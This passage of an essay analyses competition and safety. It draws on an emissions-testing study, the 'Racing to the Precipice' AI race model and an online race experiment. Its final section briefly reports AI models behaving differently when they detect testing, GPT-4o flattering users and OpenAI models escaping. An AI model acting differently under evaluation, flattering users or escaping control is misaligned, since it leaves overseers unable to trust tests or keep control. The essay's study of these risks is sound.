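Drivers usually want their cars to pass emissions tests, however much the cars pollute. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, used these tests to study a market in which customers prefer a company that breaks the rules. They analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 licensed stations in New York State between 2007 and 2010. The state fixed the price of a test, so stations couldn't attract drivers by charging less, but they could by being lenient. Most also did repairs, which could bring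 in far more money than the test. Owners whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same station the next year.

After allowing for the car's make, model, age and mileage and for the neighbourhood, each additional rival within 0.2 miles raised the chance of a pass by about 0.09 percentage points. Since only 7% of cars failed, each extra rival turned roughly one failure in 80 into a pass. The effect of each additional rival shrank as their number grew, but the sixth still made a difference.

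Bennett and colleagues never saw a mechanic cheat, so they looked for other signs that competition made stations more lenient. Stations that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars, didn't become more lenient when other stations were nearby. Competition also had little effect on the results for luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to switch stations.

The clearest sign that competition encouraged cheating was that it raised pass rates significantly more for cars built before 2001, which were easier to cheat on. A mechanic can hide a fault by erasing it from the car's computer, but the computer then has to repeat several checks while somebody drives the car. The older cars could pass with two of these checks unfinished, while newer ones were allowed only one.

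New stations were more lenient than established ones when they had rivals nearby. They had few regular customers and a poor chance of surviving, and they couldn't offer an introductory discount because the price was fixed. In 2010 the state carried out nearly 7,000 audits of stations but revoked only 66 licences and suspended 109.

Competition could therefore encourage caution at reactors and cheating at testing stations because a failure harms different people in each case. A reactor's owner loses money when it shuts down. When a dirty car passes, the station keeps a customer and the driver saves on repairs, while other people breathe the pollution. Thanassoulis (2022), a theoretical study, shows that markets with many small companies can still avoid misconduct if the companies respond to a new rival by specialising, or if the ethical choice provokes an emotional response.

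### A race that one team wins

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of an AI race, in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Customers play no part in the model. Each team chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, and its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of succeeding and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

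A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, it gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the other teams. At an enmity of 0 it doesn't mind who wins, while at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Capabilities vary at random between 0 and *μ*, so a high *μ* means that skill matters more than cutting corners. If none of the teams knows how capable anyone is, including itself, each of the *n* teams chooses

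**safety = μ / (e × n)**

or full safety if the result is above 1.

With two teams, an enmity of 1 and a *μ* of 1, safety is 0.5, so the risk of disaster is 50%. Neither team then gains by changing its safety level. If one cuts its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01. Winning is worth 0.5 to it on average, so it gains 0.005. But the cut also makes a disaster 0.01 more likely if the team wins, which happens half the time, so the expected loss is also 0.005.

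With five teams, each wins only a fifth of the time, so any disaster will usually be caused by another team. The same cut in safety would bring an expected loss of only 0.002, so the teams keep cutting until safety reaches 0.2 and the risk of disaster is 80%. With two teams, either halving enmity or doubling *μ* would make both choose full safety.

The model's most surprising result is that knowing more about teams' capabilities can increase the risk of disaster. In the example with two teams, the risk rises from 50% to 67% if each team learns its own capability, and is also 67% if both teams know everyone's. A team that knows it is weak will take more risks, and a leader that sees a rival close behind will reduce its safety precautions to stay ahead. Publishing capability scores might therefore make a race more dangerous. The result isn't evidence against publishing safety failures, because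 the model doesn't include teams checking each other's precautions.

The model also leaves out almost all the incentives that normally make a company careful before a catastrophe. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield argue that markets, liability and regulation can reward safety. They accept that competition may still lead companies to invest too little in it, and look for ways to make it easier for companies to cooperate.

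Adding a penalty to the model gives an idea of how much such rewards could matter. Suppose the team responsible for a disaster loses as much as it would have gained from a success. In the race with five teams, safety rises from 0.2 to 0.7, and the risk of disaster falls from 80% to 30%. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 70% chance of gaining 1 and a 30% chance of losing 1, so its average prize is only 0.4. Cutting safety by 0.01 therefore brings an expected gain of 0.004. If the team wins, the cut now lowers its average prize by twice as much as it did without the penalty, so the expected loss is also 0.004.

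This penalty has the same limit as liability, since no AI developer could pay for the worst disasters.

### An AI race played online

People don't necessarily behave like the teams in a model. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) analysed the choices of 338 participants recruited online. Each played a company racing against one other company. Each round, players chose between Safe development, which moved them forward by 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moved them forward by 1.5 steps and also paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, and players who tied shared the prize.

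Each Unsafe choice raised a player's risk of a setback, which wiped out all the earnings of a player who won or tied. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. For example, a player in the 60% group who chose Unsafe in a third of the rounds had a 20% risk.

The rules gave players a strong incentive to take a small risk. If both players in the 90% group chose Safe for nine rounds, each would earn 59 units. If one of them chose Unsafe once, that player would win by half a step and earn 110.4 units, with a 10% risk of losing them, for an average of about 99. The other player would earn 8.6. But if both always chose Unsafe, each would have a 90% risk of losing everything and would earn about 7 units on average.

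Players were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, although the researchers had predicted before collecting their data that they would be. Players' general willingness to take risks, which the researchers measured separately, didn't predict their choices either.

The strongest other pattern was imitation. When the race was level and a player had just chosen Safe, an Unsafe move by the rival nearly doubled the odds that the player would choose Unsafe next, enough to raise a 50% chance to about 65%.

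The effect of falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is less certain. When both players had just chosen Safe, being one step further behind raised a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third in one version of the analysis. In another version, which left out the player's first-round choice, the effect was smaller and could have been due to chance. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimated effect was slightly reversed, with those further ahead more likely to choose Unsafe again.

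Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge other limits. They found these patterns only after their predictions had failed, so another experiment needs to confirm the patterns. Every player had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much risk people would have taken without one. The setbacks harmed only the player who took the risk, whereas an AI accident may hurt people who had no part in the race. The players were risking a small payment in a short game, without colleagues, regulators or a reputation to think about.

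### Which findings apply to AI developers

Evidence from real AI companies is much harder to collect. Konisky and Teodoro could use government records of violations at every large water utility, but no comparable record exists for AI developers, and most of their safety rules are voluntary. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe an "evidence dilemma" in which AI improves quickly while evidence about its risks emerges slowly. They add that testing before release has become less reliable because models more often detect that they are being tested and behave differently when they do.

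They also report that 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and that several released models with extra safeguards because tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Competition didn't stop these companies from taking precautions, but they might have done more without rivals.

The emissions study applies most directly to flaws that users like. GPT-4o's flattery pleased users as a lenient emissions test pleases drivers, and in both cases a stricter company risked losing customers. Competition should have the opposite effect on a flaw that users hate, such as a coding tool that deletes their files, because they will leave for a safer rival. Customers can't reward either strict or lenient companies for how they handle flaws that customers never notice, such as weak monitoring of internal tests.

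The reactor study applies less well to AI developers. American developers have no equivalent of the nuclear regulator, which can close a plant before an accident. Reactor owners also earn money by keeping an existing machine running steadily, while a frontier AI developer depends heavily on building the next model, so precautions often interrupt the work it expects to profit from. An accident can still be expensive, as OpenAI found when it had to stop work on its escaped prototype.

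Konisky and Teodoro's results mainly concern public agencies, and suggest that government ownership somewhat weakens outside discipline even without a scandal. But a government may also be lenient with a private company it depends on, as Britain has been with Fujitsu. If governments come to rely on a few AI developers for defence or public services, those companies could gain some of the protection that public agencies have.

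The race experiment and the emissions study both give some reason to watch companies that are new or behind. The online players may have been trying to catch up with a rival, and the new testing stations needed customers. Neither study shows that the leaders are safe, and OpenAI was among the leading developers when its models escaped.

The percentages from the race model aren't forecasts for AI. The model gives every team the same attitude to risk, so it can't be used to test Anthropic's argument that a careful company should stay near the front. Its race also has a single winner, whereas real developers can keep selling their AI models after a rival overtakes them. If coming second is worth half as much as winning, enmity in the model falls to 0.5. Five teams would then choose a safety level of 0.4 instead of 0.2, which would still leave a 60% risk of disaster.
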